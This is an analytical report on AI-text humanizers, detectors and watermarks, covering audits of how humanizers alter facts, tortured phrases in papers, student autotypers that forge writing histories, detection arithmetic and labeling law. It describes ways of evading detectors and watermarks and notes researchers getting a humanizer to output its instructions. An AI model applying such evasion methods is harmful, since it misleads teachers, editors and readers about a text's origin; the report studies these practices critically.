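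Comparing the humanized versions with the unhumanized drafts is more useful. Jev, a general-purpose model designed to choose between options, was the strongest of the four detectors. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the human originals, Jev caught 73% of the drafts and 57% of the humanized versions. Humanizing made the text easier for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to detect. Binoculars caught 5% of the drafts and 8% of the humanized versions, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 8% and 20%. The open model made the text harder for Jev to detect while keeping nearly all the numbers and names. This is fairly good evidence that text can become harder to detect without losing many of its facts, although most of the quotations changed.

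### What a count of surviving details leaves out

The checker looks only for details from the source, so it can't detect added ones. Jabarian and Imas put AI-written passages through StealthGPT and printed some of the results. One original passage says that "many prefer" the terms "little people" and "person with dwarfism". StealthGPT's rewrite says that a "Council of Mayo Clinic" recommended in 2017 that these terms always be used, though the source mentions neither the clinic nor the year.

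Another of their examples shows how a faithful rewrite can preserve a falsehood. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a news story about a real vote in the North Dakota Senate and included quotations from two senators, Maria Rodriguez and James Mitchell. Neither senator appears in the human-written article the story was based on, and the AI seems to have invented them. StealthGPT kept both names, copied Mitchell's quotation word for word and reworded Rodriguez's. The checker would count Mitchell's quotation as kept and Rodriguez's as altered, although both are apparently fictional.

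StealthGPT then added other errors to the story. It added a state employee, Whitney Mangus, who isn't in the source, and attributed the lack of a training requirement to "a recent court loss". The bill actually failed by 20 votes to 26, as stated in the source.

All 33 texts in Wang and colleagues' main test were written by AI, and the audit didn't check whether their details were true, so it measured fidelity to the original texts rather than accuracy.

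The checker can also miss a change in what a number refers to. One source advised resting "2–3 days before the event", and the rewrite advised taking it easy "the day before". The checker counted the 2 as kept because the phrase "a second ride" appeared elsewhere. It also doesn't count misspelled building names as errors, so it ignored a rewrite that changed "Champlain Towers South" to "Champlian Towers South". Some tools make spelling mistakes fairly often. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports that an early version of Undetectable AI added spelling and grammar mistakes about as often as people make them.

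Changes in certainty are a larger gap, because a rewrite could overstate or understate how certain a claim is and still get a perfect score. Jabarian and Imas' examples include changes in both directions. StealthGPT weakened a claim that a study "would not lead to tangible change" to "not likely to lead to tangible change". In another story, a vote that "reflected" a deep divide in the original reflects it "quite clearly" in the rewrite. Neither audit counted such changes, so it is unclear which direction is more common.

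The federal texts would be a good place to count them, because the AI models had instructions to add phrases such as "may" and "tends to" to their drafts. Suppose an agency wrote that a rate fell, and the AI draft says it appears to have fallen. A humanizer that deletes "appears to" changes the draft's meaning but restores the agency's claim. A useful test would therefore compare the agency's text, the AI draft and the humanized version.

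### Invented citations and unreadable prose

For *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) read several samples from each of 19 tools, most sold as humanizers and a few as ordinary paraphrasers. Reading the rewrites by hand let them notice additions that a checker would miss. They sorted the tools into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness, ignoring how well each one evaded detectors.

The eight tools in the top tier generally kept the original's tone and vocabulary. Four in the middle tier made the writing worse but preserved its message. The other seven often added gibberish, produced incoherent sentences or distorted the meaning. One rewrite contained a row of question marks in brackets, and another ended a sentence about students with "CGSizeMake pp 18-23".

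A third gained a citation to "Westwood, 2013", which Masrour and colleagues call hallucinated. This may be the most harmful of the three additions, because a reader can see that "CGSizeMake" is a mistake but has to look up Westwood to learn that the source doesn't exist. An invented citation also makes the claim next to it look better supported than it is.

Masrour and colleagues got one popular humanizer to output its instructions, which called for only "a reasonable approximation of the full meaning of the input". They also found that tools built on language models were often more fluent than tools that mostly swapped in synonyms, but tended to stray further from the source.

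As a check on the tiers, GPT-4o compared each original with its rewrite and chose the more fluent one. It chose the rewrite 26% of the time for the top tier, 15% for the middle and 3% for the bottom, so even the best tools usually made the text less fluent by GPT-4o's ratings. Part of this could be a bias toward the AI-style prose that humanizers are supposed to remove.

All three researchers worked for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector Pangram and would benefit if people stopped trusting humanizers. They also assigned the tiers themselves. Their printed examples are still good evidence that such errors happen, but they don't show how often.

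Five of the tools also appear in Wang and colleagues' audit, and the two rankings only partly agree. WriteHuman was in the bottom tier in 2025 and altered the most details in 2026. But another bottom-tier tool altered the fewest, and StealthGPT, from the top tier, altered the second most. The tools may have changed in the nearly two years between the audits. Fluency also differs from fidelity, since a well-written sentence can contain the wrong date.

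### Does humanized text escape detection?

If humanized text were just as easy to detect as before, any damage to it would be pure loss. Whether it is depends heavily on the tool and the detector. Jabarian and Imas tested StealthGPT on AI versions of nearly 2,000 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Undetectable AI on scientific abstracts. The first three rows of this table come from Jabarian and Imas and the last two from Karr and colleagues:

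| Humanizer | Detector | AI texts missed before humanizing | AI texts missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| StealthGPT | Originality.ai | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| StealthGPT | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Undetectable AI | Pangram 3.2 | 14–19% | 97–98% |
| Undetectable AI | GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |

The ranges in the first three rows cover different genres and AI models, and those in the last two cover abstracts from two periods. Pangram caught nearly all the text from StealthGPT in 2025, but a later version missed nearly all the text from Undetectable AI in 2026. Neither result shows whether Pangram can detect humanized text in general. Pangram 4.1, which did very well in Desai and colleagues' test, is newer than both versions.

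Undetectable AI's results are even harder to reconcile. Its rewrites were the easiest to catch on the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used, with an average human probability of 13%. Karr and colleagues used a setting meant for academic writing, and the leaderboard may have used another. The texts, the detectors and perhaps the version of the tool also differed. A humanizer therefore has no single evasion rate to compare with its error rate.

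Karr and colleagues began with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Half were from 2013 to 2015, before tools like ChatGPT existed, and neither of the two AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged any of those. They then had Gemini 3 Flash edit each abstract on its own, edit it with the full article as a guide, or write a new one from the article. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts edited without the article before they were humanized, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. After humanizing, each detector flagged less than 4%.

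An author who uses AI to polish her own abstract is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole abstract and then humanizes it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the detectors, because Gemini was instructed to make the abstract sound better and more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar.

GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model, did no better as a detector. It still flagged most of the humanized AI abstracts, but it also flagged 47% of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

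Detector companies report more encouraging results, though each company's detector did best in its own test. GPTZero says that its detector caught over 90% of the text from every paraphrasing model it tested, and gives an example of a humanized text that its detector caught and Pangram's missed. In Masrour and colleagues' test, humanizing lowered GPTZero's detection rate from 99.7% to 60% at a false-positive rate of 5%, while their own detector still caught 98%.

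Masrour and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector by training a humanizer on rewrites that had previously evaded it. At its usual threshold, the detector still caught 93% of the new humanizer's output. GPT-4o rated that output better than the original text only 14% of the time, about the same as for a tool in the middle tier.

### Scientific and medical abstracts

Errors matter more in a scientific abstract than in marketing copy, because doctors and researchers may rely on it without reading the full article. The audits of such abstracts have mostly measured detection. In Alencar-Palha, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Humanization of AI-generated abstracts in oral radiology*, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote abstracts for 30 articles on dental imaging, based on the articles' methods and results. GPTZero gave these average AI probabilities:

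| Version | Written by ChatGPT | Written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Before humanizing | 86% | 71% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 87% | 95% |
| Rewritten by Gemini | 94% | 88% |
| Rewritten by HumanizeAI | 7% | 13% |
| Rewritten by StealthWriter | 3% | 3% |

The articles' original abstracts averaged 11%. Asking a chatbot to make the text sound natural didn't help, but the two dedicated tools lowered the average to about the level of human writing. *AI for scientific integrity* reported a similar result from a much smaller test of ten made-up computer science abstracts. GPTZero and Copyleaks each identified nine as AI-written. After the abstracts were humanized, GPTZero still flagged one and Copyleaks flagged none. Asking ChatGPT for human-looking text didn't evade either detector.

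Alencar-Palha and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still matched the articles' findings. This is some reason for concern because Masrour and colleagues reported fictional citations and strings of question marks in HumanizeAI's rewrites, and about one grammar, punctuation or capitalization problem per paragraph in StealthWriter's. Both tools may have improved since, but a low GPTZero score isn't evidence that they have.

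Karr and colleagues measured how the wording changed, but they didn't check the science either. Humanizing lengthened the abstracts from 180 words to 229 on average, reduced the share of long and academic words, and made the vocabulary less varied. The extra 49 words could be harmless padding, or they could include claims that the original researchers never made. Replacing a technical term with a simpler one can also change a finding, as when "large" replaces "significant" in a statistical result.

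Checking this would be fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues spent about 65 cents on computing for their whole audit, and a similar program could compare every figure in a humanized abstract with the published article. Using the researchers' own reported results would also avoid the problem of AI-written sources. Qualifications such as "in this sample" would need a separate check, preferably by someone who knows the field.

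## Reports from schools and publishing

In the audits, researchers ran humanizers on texts they had chosen for testing. Published papers and schoolwork show what happens when people use rewriting tools for their own purposes. The oldest large collection of such cases comes from science, and most of it predates ChatGPT.

### Tortured phrases

In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected strange expressions that had replaced standard terms in published papers, mainly in computer science. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor", and "random forest", a machine-learning method, had become "arbitrary timberland". When the researchers put the correct terms into Spinbot, a free website that replaces words with synonyms, they got the same kind of phrases back. Spinbot evidently treats a technical term as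 a series of ordinary words.

The substituted wording was probably meant to hide copying. Plagiarism checkers look for passages that match earlier texts, and new words make matches harder to find. Poor English is a less convincing explanation, because someone who has read enough about random forests to cite the literature has seen the term. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) also rejects that explanation.

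Some substitutions are harder to undo than "arbitrary timberland", which an expert can usually work out. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes a 2022 paper on coronary arteries in which "heart failure" became "cardiovascular breakdown". The paper also recommended treating "weakness" to reduce "dreariness and mortality". "Dreariness" must be "morbidity", but Retraction Watch could only guess that "weakness" meant anemia.

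Rewording sometimes preserved numbers better than words. One paper on logistics contains a reworded abstract about classifying Turkish tweets, which keeps all five percentages from the source. The source gives an accuracy of 63.68% for tweets about retail and 74.60% overall. The reworded version merges these into "74.60 percent of the absolute of the 63.68 percent for retail". As in the audits, counting the surviving numbers would not reveal this error. Elsewhere in the paper, CNN, short for "convolutional neural network", became "Cable News Network". That isn't a synonym, so a different tool or repeated machine translation may be responsible.

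Other numbers did change. A paper on nursing after heart-valve surgery includes an apparently unrelated, reworded description of a water-leak detector. In the source, the sensor's resistance drops below "a few hundred kilohms" when wet, but in the paper it drops to "several kilo-ohms", roughly a hundredth as much.

Besides the rewritten text, Cabanac and colleagues found copied images in these papers and references to publications that don't seem to exist. They suspect that some of the papers came from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. Such papers would have been just as unreliable if the paraphrasing had been perfect.

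### How closely this resembles evading AI detectors

In both cases somebody uses software to reword a finished text so that another program won't recognize its source, and the rewording can damage the content. But a plagiarism checker compares a text with existing texts, so almost any new wording helps, however odd. An AI detector responds to style, and odd wording can make a text look more like AI. Cabanac and colleagues ran OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text on three sources and their rewrites, and it gave these probabilities that a machine had generated the text:

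| Passage | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Water-leak detector | 3.5% | 88% |
| Classifying Turkish tweets | 0.02% | 59% |
| Deep learning on tweets | 0.2% | 97% |

The rewriting may have helped the text pass plagiarism checks, but it made this AI detector much more likely to flag it. The detector was an early one, and it also gave high scores to some machine-translated text. None of 50 abstracts from applied mathematics journals scored above 90% as published, but 20% did after Google Translate translated them into Chinese and back. The detector also missed some strange prose, giving a score of 1.5% to a passage about robot football that mentions "dark coherent regulators".

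The tools are different too. In its retraction notice for the paper on coronary arteries, the publisher Sage said that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that they come from "text spinners", which swap words using a thesaurus, and that he and his colleagues could not reproduce them with language models. The paper had also come out months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected its notice in January 2026, Retraction Watch reports. Humanizers built on language models are therefore more likely to make mistakes that read smoothly and are harder to notice, like the wrong date in the sandcastle story.

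Hiding the copying probably didn't require the wrong terms. Thousands of honest papers contain the words "random forest", so someone could keep the term and reword the rest of the passage without looking more suspicious. Most of this damage seems to come from crude tools, so it is poor evidence that evading a check has to make a text less accurate.

### Counting the cases

Cabanac and his colleagues built the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches the scientific literature for more than 8,000 known tortured phrases. It goes through 130 million papers every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). The screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, updated on 21 September 2026, lists 68 publishers, and the figures for 50 of them add up to about 26,300 flagged articles. Publishers had retracted about 9,300 of these articles, or 35%, and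 perhaps more, since some don't register their retractions properly.

The retraction rate ranges from 91% at the Public Library of Science to 1% at AIP Publishing, which probably reflects how publishers respond more than how bad the papers are. Elsevier has retracted 388 of the 409 flagged papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal that Cabanac and colleagues studied most closely in 2021. Publishers are still retracting papers. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* reported that IOP Publishing had withdrawn nearly 100 conference papers, including one that called smart grids "savvy lattices".

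Tortured phrases have been detected in only a small share of scientific articles. CNRS News, published by France's national research center, reports that more than 1,500 of the nearly 6 million articles from 2021, or fewer than 3 in 10,000, contained at least two. That was nearly four times the 416 found for 2018 by the same criteria. When articles that met these criteria were reassessed, at least 98% turned out to be plagiarism.

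The true share is probably higher, because the screener can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), researchers read 101 papers on predicting software bugs. Two contained several tortured phrases, such as "novel insects" for "new bugs". The screener found only nine more such papers among the 7,375 in the wider search. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval is 0.2% to 7%), but even the lower end is slightly above the screener's rate.

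A search that flagged every article with an awkward phrase would catch innocent authors. In The Transmitter's *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, Cabanac says that one awkward phrase may be a coincidence or a sign of difficulty with English. The autism paper had 25 such phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* therefore lists only articles with at least five matches or one obvious case, about 3% of the articles with any match.

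Even a perfect phrase list would miss successful rewrites. If 50 rewritten papers contained an absurd term, the total number of rewritten papers could still be 100 or 100,000. Authors who switch to a language model may leave no tortured phrases. Publishers also use the screener or its phrase list, in some cases to check manuscripts, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If fewer phrases reach print in future, editors could have caught them or rewriting tools could have improved, even if just as many people are rewriting copied text.

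Readers also can't tell from a published error who was careless. Spinbot can turn "error" into "blunder", but an author who read the result could have changed it back, and a reviewer could have asked about it. Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac found in *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings* that 260 of the 324 papers at a 2024 engineering conference in Ethiopia contained nonsensical text, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. All 324 papers were supposedly peer-reviewed. Both papers from the software audit contained tortured phrases from the very start, yet other researchers had cited both papers. The same tools might have done no lasting harm if the authors had checked every sentence.

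### Students who hide AI use and students who fear accusations

In June 2026 The New York Times investigated the tools that students use to hide AI writing. TikTok and YouTube are full of videos promising that students can let AI do their homework without getting caught, according to the report, which Oman Observer reprinted as *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). Only some of the videos have an ad label.

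*AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the investigation, which found that humanizers and autotypers are being promoted. An autotyper types text into a document over several hours, with fake typos, deletions and edits, so that the document's history looks like a real writing session. The finished essay can be word for word what the chatbot wrote, so its accuracy doesn't change. The autotyper damages only honesty about the essay's origin, by forging evidence that a teacher might use to check who wrote it.

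The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), another reprint, reports that even honest students are often willing to pay $10 to $20 a month for the same kind of product, because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. The apps scan an essay before the student submits it and let her rewrite any passage that looks like AI. A student who rewords her own sentences isn't misleading anybody about who wrote them, but if she has a humanizer reword them, the essay becomes partly AI-written, and her teacher would be wrong to think that all the wording is hers.

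Some companies sell tools for both detecting AI text and producing it. Grammarly offers teachers a program that looks for signs of AI in a document's history, and the same app can generate text and humanize it. GPTZero, which began as a detector, can also write a whole paper with citations. An executive at Superhuman, the company that makes Grammarly, told The New York Times that the race between detection and evasion is "ultimately, a dead end".

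The videos and prices show that there is a market for humanizers, but not how many students use them or which motive is more common. A cheat and a nervous but honest student can buy the same subscription. A survey would only partly answer these questions, because students who hide their AI use from teachers may hide it from researchers too.

A journalist's small test gives some idea of what the tools these students pay for do to a text. For Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers*, Amanda Caswell had ChatGPT write a short essay about how people domesticated dogs, then ran the opening through several tools. One changed "at least 15,000 years ago" to "centuries ago". The draft also says that people domesticated dogs "thousands of years before" they kept livestock or grew crops. All three rewrites she prints changed this to some version of "long before", which is true but less precise.

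Caswell also found that humanizing sometimes made a text more likely to be flagged, so a student could introduce errors without avoiding detection. Her examples confirm that such errors happen in ordinary use, but they come from one paragraph, so the audit of 11 commercial humanizers is better evidence of how often they happen. Caswell points out that a user has to compare the rewrite with the original line by line to trust it, which takes up any time the tool saved. A student rushing to meet a deadline is unlikely to do that.

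### People who make their own writing worse

Some people now change how they write to avoid being mistaken for an AI. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that detectors are prompting writers to rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. These changes might make the writing worse, but they don't mislead readers about its origin, because a human did write it.

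Most of these changes are cosmetic, like the spelling mistakes that help chatbots pass as human. But a typo that produces a different word can change a sentence's meaning. "The bridge is now safe" is one letter away from "The bridge is not safe", and a spelling checker would accept both.

Plainer wording looks more harmless than a typo, but it can make a text less accurate than a typo would. Replacing "utilize" with "use" keeps the meaning, but replacing "median" with "average" can change it. Suppose five houses sell for £200,000, £210,000, £220,000, £230,000 and £640,000. The median price is £220,000. A writer who calls this the average price will mislead most readers, who will take it for the mean, which is £300,000.

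It is hard to tell how common deliberate mistakes are, because they look like accidental ones. Using plainer words may not prevent detection, since the older detectors in Liang's experiment flagged plain vocabulary more often than rich vocabulary. With detectors like those, a writer who swaps precise terms for common ones could make her essay less accurate and more likely to be flagged.

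## What a real tradeoff would mean for policy

When a school or publisher uses a detector, some people will change how they write to evade it. Whether the detector does more good than harm depends partly on how those changes affect the text's accuracy.

### Three possibilities

Suppose first that evading a detector always makes text less accurate. Detection then discourages some people from passing off AI text as their own, but those who go ahead publish worse text than they otherwise would. Imagine 1,000 people who each want to publish an AI-written health article under their own name. If nobody checks, and 5% of the articles contain a serious error, readers get 50 articles with a serious error. If a detector stops half of these people, and the rest evade it with a tool that triples the error rate to 15%, readers get only 500 undisclosed AI articles, but 75 of them contain a serious error.

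If evasion multiplies the error rate by k, detection reduces the number of articles with errors only when it stops more than 1 − 1/k of AI-written articles. That threshold is half if evasion doubles the error rate and two-thirds if it triples it. The threshold would be higher if the people it stops wrote their own articles instead, since those would contain errors too. A school might still want the detector, because it cares more about who did the work than about small factual errors.

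If evasion doesn't reduce accuracy, the articles that get past a detector are as reliable as before. A detector that stopped half of the articles would leave readers with 25 bad ones instead of 50. But only the price and trouble of using an evasion tool would discourage people from evading, so the detector would stop fewer people as the tools improved, unless detectors improved as fast. Eventually it might catch only people who were careless or didn't know about the tools. The only objection to evasion would then be that it is dishonest about the text's origin.

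Finally, suppose that only poor tools damage the text. The harm then falls on the people who use those tools and on their readers. One student submits an essay with wrong dates, another pays for a better tool and submits an accurate essay, and the detector flags neither. The damage wouldn't deter many people, because a buyer sees the detector's score straight away but may never notice a changed date.

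### What detection costs honest writers

People who haven't used AI may also try to evade detectors, for fear of a false accusation. To see how much harm this could do, suppose that 10,000 students all write their own essays and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, so 100 students face a false accusation. Suppose also that 20% of the students run their essays through a humanizer first, and that nobody checks the results. If the humanizers alter a detail in 35% to 65% of these essays, as the commercial tools did in the October audit, they introduce changes into 700 to 1,300 honest essays.

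Without humanizing, those 2,000 students would have faced about 20 false accusations. Even if humanizing prevented all of them, it would alter 35 to 65 essays for each accusation prevented. The students' choice can still be reasonable, because an accusation of cheating can harm a student far more than a wrong date. But a count of false accusations can leave out most of the essays that a detector affects.

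The 20% figure is invented, and the audit's rates may not carry over to student essays. The rates apply only to texts with at least one checkable detail, which 20 of the 33 audited texts had. If the same share of essays had such a detail, the range would fall to about 420 to 790. Ignoring quotations would widen the original range to between 220 and 1,160. The audited texts were also written by AI, and a humanizer might treat a student's prose differently.

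A more accurate detector would reduce false accusations but not necessarily students' fear of them. At the false-positive rate of 0.04% cited for Pangram 3.3, four of the 10,000 students would be falsely accused. If 20% of the students still humanized their essays, as many essays would contain altered details as before. A school with a very accurate detector might therefore prevent more damage by telling students how rare false accusations are than by improving the detector further.

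The school also needs to know how far to trust each flag. In Schnell's example, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI and human essays is right in only 16% of its flags when 1% of the essays are AI-written. Evasion makes this worse. Take the same 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and suppose that the authors of half the AI essays disguise them so well that the detector misses them all. It still catches 95% of the others:

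| False-positive rate | Flags that are right if nobody evades | Flags that are right if half the AI essays evade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 9% |
| 1% | 49% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98% |

The number of innocent students accused is the same in both columns, but they make up a larger share of the accused when more of the guilty evade detection. A teacher who learned to trust the detector before humanizers became common would now trust it too much. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, evasion barely changes how trustworthy a flag is, although the school catches only half as many cheats.

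### Does making text easier to detect make it less accurate?

Watermarks allow a test of the reverse question, since they change a model's word choices to make its text easier to detect. In the largest test, summarized in Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Google served a model with the SynthID-Text watermark to some Gemini users, compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side didn't see a difference in quality either.

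The live trial covered nearly 20 million responses, according to Nemecek and colleagues, but Google ran it and published only the totals. The trial is also weak evidence about accuracy, because a user who asks when something happened usually doesn't know the answer and may give a thumbs-up to a wrong one.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, tested accuracy directly. They gave three openly available models 1,000 questions, each with a paragraph from Wikipedia that contained the answer. The models answered with and without each of six watermarks. The researchers adjusted every watermark until its detector caught a chosen share of the answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model had lost. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

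| Watermark | Loss when 50% detected | Loss when 90% detected | Loss when 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The green-list watermark did far more damage than the SynthID-style one. The other two models gave similar results. The green list damaged numbers and dates more than other kinds of facts.

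A watermark can cause such an error even if it isn't applied to the words that state the fact. In one of Ye and colleagues' illustrations, the source says a meeting is on May 12. The watermark leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", which is harmless. But the model's next words depend on what it has already written, and the new wording can weaken its attention to the date in the source and lead it to write "May 21". To test this, they switched the watermark off whenever the next token was part of a fact. The models' attention to the relevant part of the source still fell as the watermark on the preceding words became stronger.

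This weakens the argument that a watermark affects only words that don't matter. But the damage was largely avoidable. Ye and colleagues exempted from the watermark names, numbers and other factual words that appear in the source, and increased the model's attention to them. At 90% detection, these two changes reduced the green list's loss on Llama from 12.9 points to 0.9, and the SynthID-style watermark's from 2.7 to 0.4. At 98% detection, the green list's loss was still 6.3 points.

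The test was also unusually demanding. Without a watermark, the answers had a perplexity of only 1.45, which means that most words were nearly certain, leaving few choices in which to hide a signal. Reaching 90% detection with the green list raised the perplexity to 13. A company can instead use a weaker watermark and accept that it will often miss such predictable text. In Nemecek and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text on ordinary prose, the default settings detected 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages.

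The results for Gumbel-Max are hard to explain. This watermark replaces the random numbers that a model uses to choose words, but leaves the probability of each word unchanged. Averaged over many secret keys, it should correct wrong answers as often as it spoils right ones. Ye and colleagues reply that an individual answer can still depart from the specific words a fact requires. That is true, but the same can happen with ordinary random sampling. A loss of about 4 points in all three models is unlikely to be chance, so something else may have changed when Ye and colleagues raised the detection rate.

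Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Both a green-list and a Gumbel watermark lowered the scores of all four models in their main test, and the green-list watermark lowered them more. Generating two to four answers and using another model to pick the best one mostly restored the scores. This multiplies the computing needed, and it would probably improve the unwatermarked models too, so it compensates for the loss without removing the cause.

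In an independent study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) concluded that the available ways of marking text don't significantly lower its quality. This can be true of prose as a whole even if a strong watermark changes some dates.

Strong watermarks and strong humanizers can both make text less accurate, because they change word choices for a purpose other than accuracy. This can happen whether the change makes the text easier to detect, as a watermark does, or harder, as a humanizer does. The loss depends on how heavily the software changes the wording and whether it protects the facts.

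### Which models watermark their text

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models that watermark their text, from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, and Gemini's consumer products also have one.

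OpenAI is moving more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default.

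With its textGrain watermark, OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%, a result given in the title of Rijo's article. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that the method preserves the model's word probabilities and reduces repetitive output, but makes the signal harder to detect. OpenAI has thus accepted weaker detection partly to protect the text.

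Readers mostly can't check for these watermarks themselves. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organizations, including educational ones, and OpenAI limits its to approved researchers and expert organizations.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. These duties began on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply.

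According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the code requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and provide a free way to check for the mark, though they may restrict the text detector to verified experts. They must also make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. Violating Article 50 can bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

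Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 exempt grammar correction, spellchecking and translation from the law's marking requirement. But Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. A detected watermark therefore doesn't show that the law required one, let alone that somebody was hiding AI use.

A second set of duties applies to organizations that publish AI text. They must visibly label text that informs the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics or health. They can omit the label if somebody has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. PPC Land reports that the reviewer must have relevant expertise and at least check the facts, so running a spellchecker isn't enough.

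This exemption lets a publisher be less open about a text's origin in return for checking its accuracy. It resembles the case of the manager who checks the opening hours in an AI-drafted notice before signing it. The guidelines treat a text as AI-generated again if AI changes it after the editor has approved it, so an editor who ran an approved article through a humanizer would lose the exemption. This makes sense because humanizers often alter details.

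Article 50 doesn't forbid ordinary users to remove watermarks, but it could cause problems for companies that sell humanizers in the EU. A humanizer built on a language model is a generative AI system, so its provider would seem to have to mark the rewritten text, which would defeat the purpose of the product. The provider could argue that the humanizer only helps with editing and so is exempt. Puccetti noted in January that the Act doesn't define an assistive purpose. The July guidelines give examples, but they include translation, which is a broad reading of the term because translation replaces every word.

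China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which cover text and have been in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on several kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so. A tool that strips the labels would probably break this rule, but it is less clear whether a tool that only changes a text's style would.

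California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't restrict humanizers. The state legislature moved the start date to 2 August 2026. Large providers must put hidden disclosures in the content their systems generate and offer a free detection tool. If a company that licenses such a system removes its ability to add the disclosures, the provider must revoke the license.

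### Marking text at the source

The main argument for watermarks is that detecting them doesn't depend on how a person writes. A student with a plain vocabulary who never uses the AI is therefore unlikely to be flagged because of her style, so she has no reason to make her writing worse. The model doesn't have to write in a recognizable way either.

Removing a watermark may also damage the text. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that somebody who wants to remove one doesn't know which words carry it, so they have to change many words. If marked text needs heavier rewriting than unmarked text, a watermark could create a tradeoff between evasion and accuracy where there was none. That would deter some people, but others would publish less accurate text. By the calculation with the health articles, if watermarks doubled the error rate of the articles that were still published, they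 would have to stop more than half of the articles from being published to reduce the number of bad ones.

The blogger John Gruber objects to the principle of using word choice to carry hidden signals (*Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Daring Fireball, 2026). He thinks a tool shouldn't sacrifice "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" for that purpose (quoted in Keyvan, *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, 2026).

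Anthropic's answer is that the model already chooses at random between equally good words. It compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly where the moves come from the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no better or worse, but someone who knew about pi could later recognize it. This is a good answer to Gruber if the watermark leaves the probabilities alone, but a poor one for a green-list watermark, which changes them. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this difference affects factual accuracy.

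Outsiders can't check how well Anthropic's argument applies to Claude, because they can't switch off Claude's watermark and compare the results. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish matched outputs with and without the watermark, which would take few resources to produce. They also want companies to disclose the settings and undergo independent audits. It would also make sense to ask both versions factual questions and count the wrong answers, since the existing assurances are mostly about quality.

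A watermark can also mislead readers about a text's origin. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry a watermark if Claude only cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic says light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words for detection.

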